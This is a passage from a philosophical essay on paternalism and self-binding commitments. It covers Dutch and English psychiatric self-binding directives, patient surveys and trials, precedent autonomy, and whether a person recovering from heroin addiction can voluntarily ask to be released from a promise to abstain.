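Whether he is a paternalist depends on the definition. Dworkin's encyclopedia entry on paternalism counts interference as paternalistic only if the person has not consented to it. Ben-Moshe's definition is broader. One person acts paternalistically toward another if he limits her liberty or interferes with her decision-making, does so for her own good, and does so against her will, without her consent, or contrary to her values, preferences or desires. The smoker consented in what Feinberg calls the stronger sense, because she made the request herself instead of agreeing to someone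 else's proposal. On Dworkin's definition, the question is not paternalistic as long as her consent lasts. On Ben-Moshe's it may be, because she does not want to hear it tonight, and acting against her will meets the last condition even if she has consented.

The two definitions raise the problem of the Russian heir again, because we have to decide whether her consent from ten days ago still counts. On Feinberg's view, it does if she voluntarily gave up the right to withdraw it. On the common view, it counts until she withdraws it with a clear head. Suppose she says, "Don't ask me, just give it to me." If those words always ended the arrangement, her friend could never ask the question on the evenings she made the arrangement for, but if they never ended it, she would have to keep answering him long after she had sincerely changed her mind.

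The friend can check whether she is withdrawing her consent voluntarily without first settling who is right about promises. He does not yet know whether she is, and soft paternalists would let him make a brief inquiry even if she had never asked for one. Her earlier request makes the question easier to justify and less insulting, but it matters more if he then refuses to return the packet. Once she has told him, soberly and after some thought, that she no longer wants to quit, he can justify keeping the packet only by claiming that she gave up her right to be released. If she did not give up that right, his refusal is hard paternalism.

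The friend's motive also matters. Boris's wife may refuse him out of loyalty to her promise, and her refusal benefits the peasants. She is then not a paternalist on Ben-Moshe's definition, whatever we decide about consent, because she is not acting for her husband's good. A friend who keeps the cigarettes only because he gave his word is in a similar position, though most friends would also be concerned about the smoker's health. Whatever his motive, the smoker's consent covers only what she asked for. If she told him to ask one question, he cannot use that request to justify making her wait a week.

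## Psychiatric directives that ask to be treated over a later refusal

The smoker's one-sentence instruction to her friend left open which requests he should refuse and for how long. Psychiatric patients can make a similar request in writing, with a doctor's help. In a Ulysses contract, a person asks others to disregard some of her later wishes. The psychiatric version is the self-binding directive, in which a patient consents in advance to hospital admission and treatment that she expects to refuse at the time.

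Suppose Marit, a Dutch architect with bipolar disorder, has had three manic episodes. Each began with a week of sleeping three hours a night without feeling tired. She took on new projects, wrote to clients before dawn and stopped her medication because she felt better than she had for months. Within two more weeks she believed the city had secretly chosen her to rebuild its harbor. During the last episode she spent her savings and lost most of her clients, and a long depression followed. She is now well. She writes that if she sleeps less than four hours on three consecutive nights and has started writing to clients at night, she wants to take an antipsychotic drug. If she refuses it, she wants her doctors to admit her and give it to her anyway, for no longer than three weeks.

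### The Dutch procedure

Scholten, Efkemann and colleagues (2023), in *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*, compared the law in the Netherlands, Germany, and England and Wales, and found explicit provisions for such directives only in the Netherlands. They date from 2008. The current ones are in the Dutch law on compulsory mental health care, whose text appears in Officiële bekendmakingen, the government's official publications. Marit's directive would go through these steps:

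1. Marit and the clinician responsible for her care write the directive together. They describe the circumstances in which she must receive compulsory care to prevent serious harm, the care itself and its maximum duration, when it must end, how long the directive remains valid, and which relatives to contact.
2. An independent doctor, or another expert of a kind the minister has approved, certifies that she has decision-making capacity, which means that she can understand, retain, weigh and communicate what this decision requires.
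3. Marit, her clinician and the hospital's medical director sign the directive, and the public prosecutor receives a copy.
4. When the signs appear and she refuses help, her clinician can ask the prosecutor to prepare an application for a court order. The medical director then obtains a report from a psychiatrist who is independent of the hospital and has not treated her for at least a year. This psychiatrist sees the directive and reports on her symptoms, the harm they are causing and the care she needs.
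5. The prosecutor decides, within four weeks at most, whether she meets the criteria for compulsory care. If so, the application goes to court with the directive attached.
6. A judge hears Marit, unless she is unable or unwilling to speak, and gives her lawyer a chance to respond. The judge must rule within three working days, whereas other applications allow three weeks.
7. If the judge grants the order, her clinicians may give the care it lists despite her objection. This can include medication, supervision, restrictions on her movements, seclusion and admission. A first order lasts six months at most.

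Marit's husband may be the first to notice that she has stopped sleeping, but neither he nor her clinician can activate the directive alone. The directive also does not replace the ordinary legal test. *Autonomy and compulsory care in the Netherlands* (2025) summarizes that test as a mental disorder, a resulting risk of harm to the patient or others, and care that is proportionate and a last resort. The directive helps mainly as evidence. A psychiatrist who had never met Marit would not worry about three short nights, but might after reading her account of what followed the last three times she slept this little.

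The procedure is slow for an illness that can develop in two weeks. Scholten and colleagues report that authorization can take more than four weeks, by which time Marit could have spent her savings again. Van Melle, van der Ham and colleagues (2023), who interviewed Dutch patients and professionals, report that few people have completed a directive and that clinicians rarely base compulsory care on one. *Choosing to limit choice* (2012) warned that too many detailed rules would work against patients' empowerment.

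A draft bill the government published for consultation on Internetconsultatie.nl in 2025 would shorten the wait. Once the application had reached the court, Marit's clinician could start compulsory care before the judge ruled, provided that the circumstances Marit described had arisen and she met the ordinary criteria. The bill is not on a list, published in Officiële bekendmakingen, of health legislation the government planned to send to parliament between spring 2026 and early 2027.

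### England and Wales after the 2025 Act

If Marit lived in London, she could write the same document, but nobody would have to carry it out. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, adults can make a binding advance refusal of treatment, and withdraw it while they have capacity, but they cannot demand treatment in advance. Doctors who detain a patient under the Mental Health Act 1983 can also override many advance refusals of psychiatric treatment. Scholten and colleagues describe a proposal that works within these laws. Marit would write in advance that she wanted to be assessed under the 1983 Act as soon as particular symptoms appeared. The two doctors and the specialist social worker assessing her could take this request into account, but they would still have to agree that she needed to be in hospital.

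The Mental Health Act 2025 received Royal Assent on 18 December 2025, according to the legal website Mental Capacity Law and Policy. It formally recognizes advance choice documents, in which people record their preferences for future psychiatric care. Section 44 requires NHS England and local health bodies to tell people about these documents and help some of them write one. The Royal College of Psychiatrists notes in *Mental Health Bill (England and Wales) receives Royal Assent* (2026) that this falls short of a parliamentary committee's recommendation of a statutory right to such a document. Clinicians must consider the document but need not follow it. According to NHS Providers, which represents NHS trusts, a clinician who decides against it will have to give a reason.

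Section 44 was not in force at Royal Assent. Some sections took effect on 18 February 2026 and, according to Mental Health Law Online, two more followed on 6 April, but section 44 was not among them. Mental Capacity Law and Policy gave no timetable for the other changes.

Dutch law gives legal weight to a patient's advance request for compulsory care, but less to an advance refusal. *Differential treatment of individuals with mental health conditions in high-consequence decision-making* (2025) notes that Dutch clinicians may treat a person despite her advance refusal if she meets the criteria for compulsory care, so her refusal gives way when she is a danger to herself or others. This difference is hard to reconcile with a defense of the arrangement as respect for the patient's earlier will.

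### Reasons given by people with bipolar disorder

*Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder* (Gergel, Das and colleagues, 2021) is the largest study of patients' views. It analyzed an online survey that the charity Bipolar UK sent in 2017 to the 20,134 people on its mailing list. One question was whether it was a good idea for a person to have her advance care plan respected "even if they no longer agree with it during an episode of illness". Of the 932 people with bipolar disorder who completed the survey, 719 (77 percent) said definitely or probably yes, 90 (10 percent) said no, and 120 (13 percent) were undecided.

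The researchers then studied the reasons that 565 respondents had written in their own words. Of the 463 supporters in this group, 411 (89 percent) wrote that illness distorted their thinking or decisions, and many described a sharp change between states. Thirteen percent mentioned practical benefits such as getting treatment or reducing the risk of suicide, and 8 percent mentioned benefits such as empowerment. One supporter who had given staff permission to detain her wrote, "It gives back the power to me."

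The 65 opponents gave more varied reasons. About half had practical worries, such as that a person might change her mind while well and forget to update the document. Twenty-six argued that thinking during an episode could still be valid, and the same number objected that overruling it would be disrespectful or violate their rights. One opponent enjoyed mania, found it productive and feared being pressed by a psychiatrist to agree to hospital treatment for it anyway. This person's refusal of treatment during mania would express a settled value, unlike a directive signed under pressure.

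These figures come from a small and self-selected group. Only 5.6 percent of the people on the mailing list completed the survey or its version for carers. Most of the 565 respondents were white British women, and two-thirds had a degree. The question also began with the premise that "some people think" such a statement is a good idea, which may have encouraged support. But 36 percent of supporters had been detained at least once, compared with 25 percent of opponents, so supporters were more likely to know from experience what they were supporting.

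Many more people like the idea than use the documents that already exist. *Advance Decision Making in Bipolar* (2020) reports two surveys in which 11 and 17 percent of people with bipolar disorder had written an advance statement requesting treatment, and 10 and 6 percent had formally refused treatment in advance. In the Dutch, German and British studies that Scholten and colleagues compared, patients and professionals worried mostly about practical matters, such as whether anyone would find the directive in a crisis. They said little about whether the person who signed it was still the same person, a question philosophers have discussed more.

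### What the trials tested

Randomized trials have studied documents weaker than self-binding directives, such as joint crisis plans. A joint crisis plan records a patient's wishes for a future crisis, as agreed with her clinical team, usually with the help of an independent facilitator. *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives* explains that a self-binding directive differs because the patient consents in advance to involuntary care and cannot revoke that consent in the circumstances the directive covers.

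| Trial | Document | Participants | Compulsory admission or treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Henderson and colleagues, England, 2004 | Joint crisis plan | 160 | 13% with a plan, 27% without |
| CRIMSON, England, 2013 | Joint crisis plan | 569 | 18% with a plan, 20% without |
| DAiP, France, 2022 | Directive written with a peer worker | 394 | 27% with a directive, 40% without |

Encouraged by the first English trial, Thornicroft, Farrelly and colleagues (2010) designed CRIMSON, which was more than three times as large and found no significant effect. This may be because not all the clinicians were committed to the plans. According to *Advance decision-making in mental health*, their involvement varied, and some believed they already shared decisions with patients. In the French trial, all the participants had been in hospital under compulsion in the previous year, so they had more to gain from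 a good plan. The facilitators were specially trained peer support workers with no other clinical duties.

Meta-analyses are more favorable than the CRIMSON trial alone. Mark de Jong and colleagues (2016) pooled four trials of advance statements with 1,102 participants and found a 23 percent lower risk of compulsory admission. Emma Molyneaux and colleagues (2019) found a 25 percent reduction across five trials of crisis planning. But *Advance decision-making in mental health* notes that the trials differ considerably and that reviewers of the same trials have disagreed, with one finding too few data for firm recommendations. *Zero Tolerance for Coercion?* reports that when reviewers grouped crisis plans with other kinds of shared decision-making, they found only a weak association with fewer compulsory admissions across six trials.

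None of these trials tested a directive that bound clinicians to treat a patient over her later refusal. Even in the Netherlands, where the law provides for such directives, Ruchlewska, Wierdsma and colleagues (2014) compared crisis plans that patients wrote with an advocate with plans that they wrote with a clinician. A 2026 Dutch guideline in Richtlijnendatabase concludes that "self-management tools" produce a clinically relevant fall in compulsory admissions, but reports mixed findings on how long admissions last. These tools include self-binding directives, crisis plans and several others, so the guideline's conclusion does not establish that binding directives work.

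Compulsory admissions are also a poor measure of whether Marit's directive succeeds, because she has asked for one. If her doctors admit her against her will in the first week and she goes home after ten days with her savings and clients intact, a trial using that measure would record a failure. A better trial would measure days in hospital, money lost, suicide attempts, and whether patients say after recovering that they are glad someone overruled them.

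### Precedent autonomy

Surveys and trials cannot settle whether Marit's earlier decision should have authority over her later treatment. Philosophers call this kind of authority precedent autonomy, and its best-known defender is the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin. His *Life's Dominion* (1993) distinguishes experiential interests, such as enjoying things and avoiding pain, from critical interests, which are interests in living by one's own convictions about what makes a life good.

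Dworkin's main example is Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease who is plainly happy. She enjoys peanut butter sandwiches and painting much the same picture each time. He supposes that, years earlier, she signed a document refusing treatment for any other life-threatening illness once she had dementia. He thinks her doctors should obey it. On his view, autonomy matters because it lets people shape their lives according to their own character and convictions. Margo can no longer do this, so her present wishes are not an exercise of autonomy that could compete with her earlier decision.

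Rebecca Dresser's reply, *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995), questions whether most people care as much as Dworkin does about their lives forming a coherent whole. She also argues that people who sign such documents know little about what dementia will be like, and that nobody can correct their misunderstandings once the dementia is severe. If doctors follow the document, a woman who enjoys her sandwiches will die. Agnieszka Jaworska, in *Respecting the Margins of Agency* (1999), argues that many people with Alzheimer's can still value things, which means thinking them worth wanting and not merely wanting them. They may keep this ability long after they have lost their grasp of their lives as a whole. She thinks this ability gives them critical interests in the present, and that others should respect what they now value.

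The case for precedent autonomy is in some ways stronger for Marit than for Margo. Marit has been through mania three times, so she knows what she is deciding about, and she will probably recover within months and have to live with the results. But Jaworska's argument is a bigger problem for Marit's directive than for Margo's, because a woman in her first week of mania values her new projects intensely and can explain what is good about them.

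Dworkin would not have let the directive govern that first week if Marit still had capacity. He imagined a Jehovah's Witness who signs a document refusing blood transfusions, even if he later begs for one. If the man is competent when he begs, Dworkin wrote, respect for his autonomy does not require his doctors to ignore him. If he is deranged, and would be appalled after recovering to learn that he had received blood, giving it to him violates his autonomy. By the same reasoning, Marit's directive has authority when she believes that the city has chosen her to rebuild its harbor, but not while she is only sleeping too little and can still decide for herself.

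### Revoking while still capable

On the fifth day of little sleep, Marit tells her nurse that she is withdrawing the directive. She can describe the drug, its side effects and what happened last time. She says this time is different because she has a real commission and is just working hard. A psychiatrist examines her and concludes, with some hesitation, that she still has capacity.

Scholten and colleagues consider it impermissible to override a refusal by someone with capacity. Gergel and colleagues list alternatives from writers who disagree. Some would apply a directive whether or not the patient had capacity. Others would put a patient's long-term values ahead of the ones she holds when unwell, use risk as the trigger, or treat capacity as a matter of degree. Most of the survey's respondents seem to have assumed that a directive would apply only once they could no longer decide for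 themselves. But the survey question was about disagreement "during an episode of illness" and did not mention a patient who still had capacity, so we can't infer from their support for directives what they would want done with Marit on the fifth day.

The best argument for overriding Marit's refusal while she still has capacity is that she wrote the directive to get help in the first week. In many countries, doctors can already detain people with a mental disorder who are a danger to themselves without a directive, so one that takes effect only when she loses capacity may not get her treated much sooner. She also foresaw that she would object. On Feinberg's strict view of promises like the one the Russian heir obtained from his wife, she has knowingly given up the right to be released from the directive, and her doctors should refuse to release her.

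Jennifer Radden's *Second Thoughts* (1994) raises the opposite concern, that people need to be free to revoke decisions about their own future. We normally let people reverse such decisions without making them prove that the second thought is better than the first. This freedom matters more for Marit than for the smoker, because the smoker can buy another packet if her friend wrongly keeps hers, while Marit can't undo an injection or a week in a locked ward. Dresser opposed psychiatric commitment contracts as early as 1982.

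Soft paternalism allows a position between these two because voluntariness and capacity differ. Feinberg's model includes elevated mood and agitation among the temporary distortions, and they can make a choice less voluntary well before they remove the ability to make it. On the fifth day, Marit may therefore have capacity and still not be choosing voluntarily enough to cancel a safeguard against losing her livelihood. That would justify examining her the same day, visiting her daily and waiting a few days before the revocation takes effect. Her husband could also hold her bank cards during the wait if she had asked for this in the directive. Doubt about voluntariness would not justify forced medication or admission, which go well beyond finding out what she wants. Loss of capacity is a better trigger for those measures because an independent doctor can assess it and Marit's lawyer can contest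 the finding before a judge.

Under this compromise, some patients will deteriorate during the wait, and a few will do themselves serious damage that earlier treatment would have prevented. A careful assessment of capacity can reduce that harm. Capacity includes the ability to weigh information, and a person may recite the facts of her last episode while giving them no weight. Marit's directive is useful because it records how she reasoned about the same facts when she was well. But her doctors must not treat her objection as a symptom just because she predicted it. Feinberg's rule against circular reasoning requires independent evidence, such as her sleep, speech and spending.

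To distinguish a change of mind from something more like a lapse, the examiner can also ask whether she still wants doctors to treat her over her objections when she is manic. If she says that she does, but that she is not manic now, she has kept her goal and disputes only whether she is manic, which an independent psychiatrist can assess. If she says she never wants it again because the drug left her unable to draw for four months, she is rejecting the arrangement itself, and it matters when she came to this view. If she told her husband so in October, while she was well, she has changed her mind and only failed to update the directive, as several of the survey's respondents feared they might. If she first thought of it on the fourth night without sleep, her doctors have reason to wait and ask her again.

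Dutch law already includes a check of this kind. Under article 4:3 of the text in Officiële bekendmakingen, Marit may change or withdraw her directive at any time, but the rules for making one also apply to withdrawing it. An independent doctor must again certify that she has capacity, which is hardly disrespectful, since she passed the same examination when she signed. However, the article sets no deadline for the examination. Read literally, it also requires her clinician and the medical director to sign the withdrawal, so the people who would treat her could keep her bound by declining to sign, even if nobody doubts her capacity. The independent doctor's certificate should be enough to release her, and the doctor should have to see her within days.

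## Heroin prescription and whether a decision to relapse is voluntary

Marit's mania ends within months, so her doctors can wait until she recovers and then ask what she wants, but heroin addiction can last for decades. If it leaves people unable to decide about heroin, a person who promised to abstain can never validly ask for release.

Suppose Owen stopped using heroin three months ago, after injecting it for fifteen years. He asked his sister to keep his bank card and to drive him to a clinic each month for an injection that blocks the effects of heroin. The night before his next appointment, he asks for the card and tells her he isn't going. She has to decide whether his choice is voluntary. Researchers who offered heroin to people addicted to it faced a similar problem, because they needed the participants' voluntary consent.

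### Recruitment and consent in the trials

British doctors have prescribed heroin since 1926, and Switzerland opened special clinics in the 1990s, according to *NAOMI*, an account of a later Canadian trial. Patients at a Basel clinic receive heroin twice a day, along with medical care, weekly support sessions and help from social workers. The 29 patients there who completed the study described in *Effects of cortisol administration on craving in heroin addicts* had used heroin for an average of 23 years.

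The trials recruited people for whom other treatments had failed. In Geneva, Thomas Perneger and colleagues (1998) enrolled 51 people who were in poor health, lived on the margins of society and had failed in at least two drug treatments. They gave 27 of them injectable heroin with medical and social support. The other 24 had conventional treatment, usually methadone, while they waited. Six months later, one person in the heroin group and ten in the other group were still using street heroin every day. In Canada, Eugenia Oviedo-Joekes and colleagues (2009) compared injectable heroin with oral methadone in 226 people. After a year, 88 percent of the heroin group were still in treatment, compared with 54 percent of the methadone group.

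Canadian participants could get medical heroin only by joining the study, and only for a limited time. *Policy makers ignoring science and scientists ignoring policy* questions whether people in this position can consent without duress. A common answer is that the offer took away none of their existing options. That answer addresses pressure from the researchers, but the addiction itself might also undermine consent.

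### Charland's challenge and the replies

Louis Charland raised that objection in *Cynthia's Dilemma* (2002). Competent consent requires the ability to weigh the risks and benefits of an offer. Charland held that addiction is by definition compulsive, and that in heroin addiction an inflated concern for the drug displaces a person's stable values. Someone in this condition will overrate the benefits of a trial that supplies heroin. *Problems of Control* explains that Charland would therefore reverse the usual presumption that adults have decision-making capacity, and notes that English courts have reasoned similarly about patients with anorexia who refuse to be fed.

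Bennett Foddy and Julian Savulescu (2006) replied that people addicted to heroin can resist it when they have reason to, and often do. The Geneva trial supports them. When the six months were over, the 24 people who had been waiting could have heroin too, but only nine accepted. Henden and Bærøe (2015), in *Providing free heroin to addicts participating in research*, suggest that the rest found regular appointments too burdensome. Whatever their reasons, most of the 24 turned down free heroin, which is hard to explain if nobody addicted to it can refuse it.

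Charland could answer that he meant distorted weighing, which doesn't require an irresistible desire. Krieger (2026), in *An ethical defense of safer supply*, has a better reply to this version. People with severe addictions still care about their health, their limbs and their friends. A man who injects xylazine, a sedative that causes terrible wounds, may still seek treatment because he doesn't want to lose an arm. Krieger also observes that addiction impairs the choice of whether to use a drug far more than the choice of where to get it. People who join a heroin trial are mostly choosing between a clinic and a dealer, and their wish for the safer supply probably reflects the same values anyone else would have.

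This is a good defense of consent in the trials, but it doesn't help Owen much. He is choosing between using and not using, which is the choice that Krieger thinks addiction impairs. So we can accept that people addicted to heroin can consent to a prescription and still wonder whether Owen's request for release is voluntary.

Henden and Bærøe worry about consent for a different reason. On their definition, a choice is nonvoluntary if a person makes it because he has no other acceptable option. Someone who can no longer bear life on the street, and who believes after many failures that he cannot abstain, may see the trial as his only acceptable option. If he consents for that reason, his consent may be nonvoluntary even if he is able to resist heroin. They want researchers to assess each person's circumstances and beliefs, but concede that they have no direct evidence of how participants reason.

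The definition seems too broad. A cancer patient who accepts chemotherapy because she would otherwise die also has only one acceptable option, and nobody thinks her consent is invalid. But the belief that abstinence is impossible is important for requests like Owen's. If he says "I can't do this", he may still want to be free of heroin but have given up hope. In that case he hasn't changed his goal, and if he could in fact abstain, his request is based on a false belief. His sister should therefore ask whether he no longer wants to abstain or no longer believes he can.

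### What theories of addiction imply for his request

*Addiction and autonomy* (Henden, 2023) describes Harry Frankfurt's traditional picture of an unwilling addict, who wants to act on his desire to abstain but acts on an irresistible desire for the drug instead. If addiction always worked this way, Owen's sister could disregard any request to use heroin and still trust his promise to abstain, since he made it against the pull of the drug. But Frankfurt also imagined a willing addict, who is delighted with his condition and would restore the addiction if it faded. Under a rule that treats every request as compelled, such a person could never have his request accepted as voluntary.

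Few philosophers now think that desires for drugs are irresistible, but many think that addiction impairs control. Neil Levy's explanation starts from hyperbolic discounting, in which the value a person places on a reward rises steeply as it comes within reach. On Monday, Owen judges that abstaining on Friday would be better. By Friday evening, with heroin nearby, he judges that using would be better, and by Sunday he again thinks abstaining would have been better. He uses because he wants to, but these shifts prevent him from carrying out plans that express what he values over time. His sister could reduce the effect by asking him to decide about something further off, such as the injections due in two and three months. If he would cancel those too, his request looks less like a passing shift of judgment.

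Richard Holton and Kent Berridge, in *Addiction Between Compulsion and Choice* (2013), explain impaired control by drugs' effect on learning. Repeated use sensitizes the brain's dopamine system, so that places, people and equipment associated with the drug trigger a strong desire for it. The desire can persist long after withdrawal, even in someone who no longer enjoys the drug or thinks it worth taking. People can resist, but resisting takes effort that they may not be able to sustain. On this account, his sister should ask what happened that day. If he ran into his old dealer an hour ago, she has a specific reason to suggest that they talk again in the morning.

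Pickard (2026), in *What Would You Do Alone in a Cage With Nothing but Cocaine*, asks why people keep using drugs despite terrible harm to themselves. According to the Publishers Weekly review, she rejects the "diseased brain" model and doubts that any single theory fits everyone. For some people, she argues, being an addict is a valued identity, with its own routines and friends. They may be unable to imagine who they would be without it, so recovery threatens their sense of self. Relapse can then be a choice the person has reasons for, even if it is very bad for him.

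Pickard's evidence about identity comes partly from smokers. The psychologist Robert West asked a group of long-term smokers who had quit that week whether they considered themselves smokers or ex-smokers, and they divided evenly. Six months later, half of the self-described ex-smokers were still abstinent, and all of the self-described smokers were smoking again. The study was informal, and people who had found the first week easy may have been more likely to call themselves ex-smokers, though Pickard reports that larger studies also associate such identities with abstinence. If the identity itself helps, asking the smoker whether she still wants to be a non-smoker, as her friend wanted to do, might strengthen her resolve as well as reveal it. By the same reasoning, a holder who treats someone as an addict with no say in the matter may be encouraging the identity that person is trying to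 leave behind.

At the other end of the range, Foddy and Savulescu regard addictive desires as strong but ordinary desires for pleasure, and presume they are authentic. Gene Heyman, in *Addiction* (2009), also explains addiction by the ordinary principles of choice. He cites national surveys in which most people who had ever been dependent on illegal drugs had stopped by about the age of thirty, usually without treatment. In his account, people get into trouble by choosing one day at a time. Each day, using may seem better than abstaining, although a year of using is much worse than a year of abstaining.

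If Foddy and Savulescu are right, Owen's request deserves the same initial trust as a request to abandon a diet. On Heyman's account, Owen's sister can also ask him to compare the next year with heroin to the next year without it. On either account, his request may still be involuntary because he is drunk, misinformed or in despair, but his addiction is not a separate reason to doubt that it is voluntary.

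### Drugs against money

Experiments can test whether people with addictions are able to turn down a drug. Carl Hart and colleagues (2000) recruited regular crack cocaine users who were not seeking treatment and had them live on a hospital ward. In each session, participants smoked a sample dose of cocaine, then chose several times between another dose of the same size and an alternative worth $5, either cash or a shopping voucher. They usually chose large doses over the alternative, but often chose the alternative over small doses. They turned down cocaine more often for cash than for vouchers. Hart later reported that methamphetamine users chose the drug over $5 about half the time and almost never chose it over $20.

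The participants made these choices under unusual conditions, since they were comfortable, knew that more cocaine was coming and had not promised anyone to abstain. Outside the laboratory, trials of contingency management pay people for proof that they have not used a drug. Stephen Higgins and colleagues (1994) randomly assigned 40 cocaine-dependent adults to counseling alone or counseling with vouchers, which they earned during the first 12 weeks for cocaine-free urine samples. Seventy-five percent of the voucher group completed the 24 weeks of treatment, compared with 40 percent of the counseling-only group. The longest period of continuous abstinence averaged 11.7 weeks in the voucher group and 6 weeks in the counseling-only group.

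Kevin Volpp and colleagues (2009) offered about half of 878 smokers at a large American company up to $750 for joining a program and quitting. Nine or twelve months after enrollment, 14.7 percent of this group had quit, compared with 5 percent of those who received only information. Six months later, the figures were 9.4 and 3.6 percent.

Results like these refute the claim that addicted people have no control over whether they use, because an involuntary event such as a seizure doesn't stop when someone offers the patient money. The results also show that a holder can sometimes do more good by making abstinence immediately rewarding than by questioning a person's competence.

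But they don't show that control is normal. About 85 percent of the smokers whom Volpp and colleagues paid had not quit, although $750 is a lot of money to give up for a habit that many of them presumably wanted to lose. They might have preferred smoking, or quitting might have been too hard for them, and we can't tell which from the trial. Levy's account also predicts that small immediate rewards will work where large distant ones fail. A man who turns down a dose for $20 today but ignores the likely loss of his career next year is responding to incentives, yet we might doubt that his choices express what he values.

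Voluntariness is also hard to infer from control. As Henden and Bærøe suggest, someone may be able to resist a drug but not try because he believes he can't. And being unable to resist wouldn't prove that a person chose against his will, since Frankfurt's willing addict would take the drug even if he could resist it. The experiments therefore give Owen's sister a reason not to dismiss his request automatically, but they can't show whether it is a lapse or a change of mind.

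### Naltrexone as self-binding

Owen's monthly injection contains naltrexone, a drug that occupies the brain's opioid receptors without activating them. If he takes an ordinary dose of heroin in the four weeks after an injection, he will feel little or nothing. He had to be free of opioids for at least a week before the first injection, because naltrexone can otherwise cause sudden, severe withdrawal. The drug doesn't stop him from buying heroin, and trying to overcome the block with a very large dose could kill him.

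Naltrexone injections work well while people continue them. Evgeny Krupitsky and colleagues (2011) gave monthly injections of naltrexone or a placebo to 250 Russian patients who had recently completed detoxification. Over 24 weeks, the median patient was abstinent in 90 percent of weeks on naltrexone and 35 percent on the placebo. In an American trial of 308 people with criminal convictions or charges, Joshua Lee and colleagues (2016) found that 43 percent relapsed during 24 weeks of injections, compared with 64 percent of those receiving usual care. About a year after the injections ended, the two groups had the same rate of opioid-free urine samples.

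The injection lasts about a month and can't be removed, so Owen can't be released from his promise during that time, even if he has soberly changed his mind or breaks a leg and needs strong painkillers. Implants can last for several months, but a surgeon can usually remove one. If Owen had an implant and still had capacity, he could withdraw his consent to it, and a surgeon should not leave it in place merely because he once asked for it. The surgeon could reasonably ask why he wanted it out and warn him that overdose is more likely after abstinence because tolerance to heroin falls.

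Monthly injections give Owen a regular chance to reconsider, and after three months he is in fairly good condition to do so, being neither intoxicated nor in acute withdrawal. But the block is wearing off just as he has to decide, so heroin's effects are becoming available to him again, and Levy would expect his judgment to shift at that point. His sister can ask him to wait a day or two before she returns the card. She can't make him have the injection, and neither can the clinic if he has capacity and refuses.

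The bioethicist Arthur Caplan would sometimes go further. In *Denying Autonomy in Order to Create It* (2008), he argued that addicted people may be competent enough to refuse treatment and still lack autonomy, because the addiction governs their behavior. Forcing them to take naltrexone for a limited time could therefore restore their ability to choose. He compared this to rehabilitation after a devastating injury, when staff may continue treatment even though the patient at first wants them to stop.

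Caplan's argument has some force for a person who is using heavily and can't get through a day without heroin. But Caplan assumes that this person's refusal comes from the addiction and that naltrexone will remove the addiction's influence, and both assumptions need evidence in the particular case. Naltrexone blocks heroin's effects but doesn't necessarily end the desire for it. Foddy and Savulescu would deny that there is any missing autonomy to restore. And if the treatment does work, its justification soon disappears, because after a month or two without heroin the person should be able to decide for himself. If he then refuses the next injection, Caplan can't easily say that his refusal doesn't count. Owen has already reached this stage voluntarily.

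### Feinberg's informed drug user

Feinberg's reasons for letting an informed heroin user go ahead are clearest in the conversation between Mr. Roe and his doctor in *Hard Cases for the Harm Principle*. Feinberg considers three replies Roe might give when the doctor says that the drug will harm him. One is that he is willing to risk his health for pleasure. If Roe instead replies that the drug won't harm him, he is mistaken about a medical fact, and the state may side with the doctor because Roe has not chosen to take a harmful substance. If he replies that he wants to harm himself, the choice is so odd that others may presume it is nonvoluntary, but they must let him proceed if he can convince an impartial panel that it is voluntary.

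Roe's third reply, that the pleasure is worth the risk, may express a serious philosophy of life. Feinberg thought that a state with the power to declare such convictions "sick" would inevitably misuse it. When a drug's dangers resemble those of long-term smoking, he did not think that taking an unreasonable risk was strong evidence of a nonvoluntary choice.

Heroin is hard to place in this scheme because its dangers depend on where it comes from. A supervised dose of known strength is much safer than a street dose, especially for someone who has lost his tolerance. Riskier choices need to be more voluntary, so Owen's decision would need to be more voluntary if he planned to buy from a dealer than if he planned to ask a doctor for a prescription. If he wants relief from craving, his sister should also make sure he knows about methadone and buprenorphine, which can reduce cravings at much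 lower risk.

Feinberg also distinguished drug use from drug sales in *Harm to Self*. A law against selling drugs interferes with the buyer's choice as well as the seller's. If its purpose is to protect a buyer who genuinely consents, it is paternalistic toward him, even though only the seller goes to prison. In Feinberg's view, a doctor who prescribes heroin therefore doesn't wrong the patient just because the drug may harm him, provided the patient's consent is genuine.

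Owen would most likely give a reply that Roe doesn't include. He might say that he knows what heroin does and wishes he didn't want it, but that he wants it tonight. Feinberg could have classed this as neurotic compulsion or ordinary weakness of will, so the theories of addiction matter here. The reply also shows that Owen still has his goal, so his sister would have good reason to think he is lapsing.

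### A general presumption or a look at the moment

Charland's reversed presumption would be cautious, and Owen could die if he were mistakenly released from his commitment. But the presumption would be very hard to rebut. A diagnosis of addiction can stay with a person for decades. If every wish to use heroin is evidence of the addiction, and the addiction is the reason for disregarding the wish, nothing he says can count in his favor. Feinberg's rule against circular reasoning excludes this. There is also little direct evidence for such a strong presumption. Henden quotes Charland's own complaint that nobody had properly tested the decision-making capacity of patients in the heroin trials with up-to-date instruments.

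Looking for temporary impairments makes more sense. Krieger, following Foddy and Savulescu, would obtain consent to a heroin prescription only when a person is neither severely intoxicated nor in severe withdrawal. He adds that timing matters because people with addictions give immediate drug use too much weight. The same precautions suit a request for release. If Owen is intoxicated, in withdrawal or shaken by a sudden craving, his sister should postpone the decision and help him get medical care if he needs it. If he is calm and still asks for release the next day, his history of addiction alone doesn't entitle her to keep his card.

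Addiction does give her a reason to check, since these states are common in addicted people and a first dose after abstinence is dangerous. This is much weaker than saying she should presume he is incompetent. She would be asking about his condition that evening, and an answer could satisfy her.

Henden describes a man for whom this approach may not be enough. John, an alcoholic, left rehabilitation for the first time at fifty. His employer had warned him that he would lose his job if he drank, and his doctor that he would probably die. He knew all this, but it seemed "dim, distant, blurry", while life without alcohol seemed almost unimaginable. He bought a liter of vodka and felt relieved. Henden thinks John may have been a willing addict but that his autonomy was impaired, because years of drinking to manage his emotions had crowded out his other values. John stopped drinking after he lost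 his job and, for a while, the use of his legs. When he spoke to Henden, he had been sober for eleven years and found life much better.

John would probably have passed a check for intoxication, withdrawal and basic knowledge of the risks. Henden's account explains what that check would have missed, but if a holder could refuse release whenever someone's values had developed in the wrong way, a willing addict could never be released. The holder could instead examine John's beliefs. He expected to become "a sort of husk" without alcohol, and he discounted what recovering alcoholics told him because he thought he was different. His prediction about his own life turned out to be false. The holder could have challenged it, introduced him to people who had once thought the same, and asked him to try a few more weeks before deciding. If he had listened to all this and still wanted to drink, Feinberg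 would have required the holder to release him.

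## Gambling self-exclusion and the procedures for lifting it

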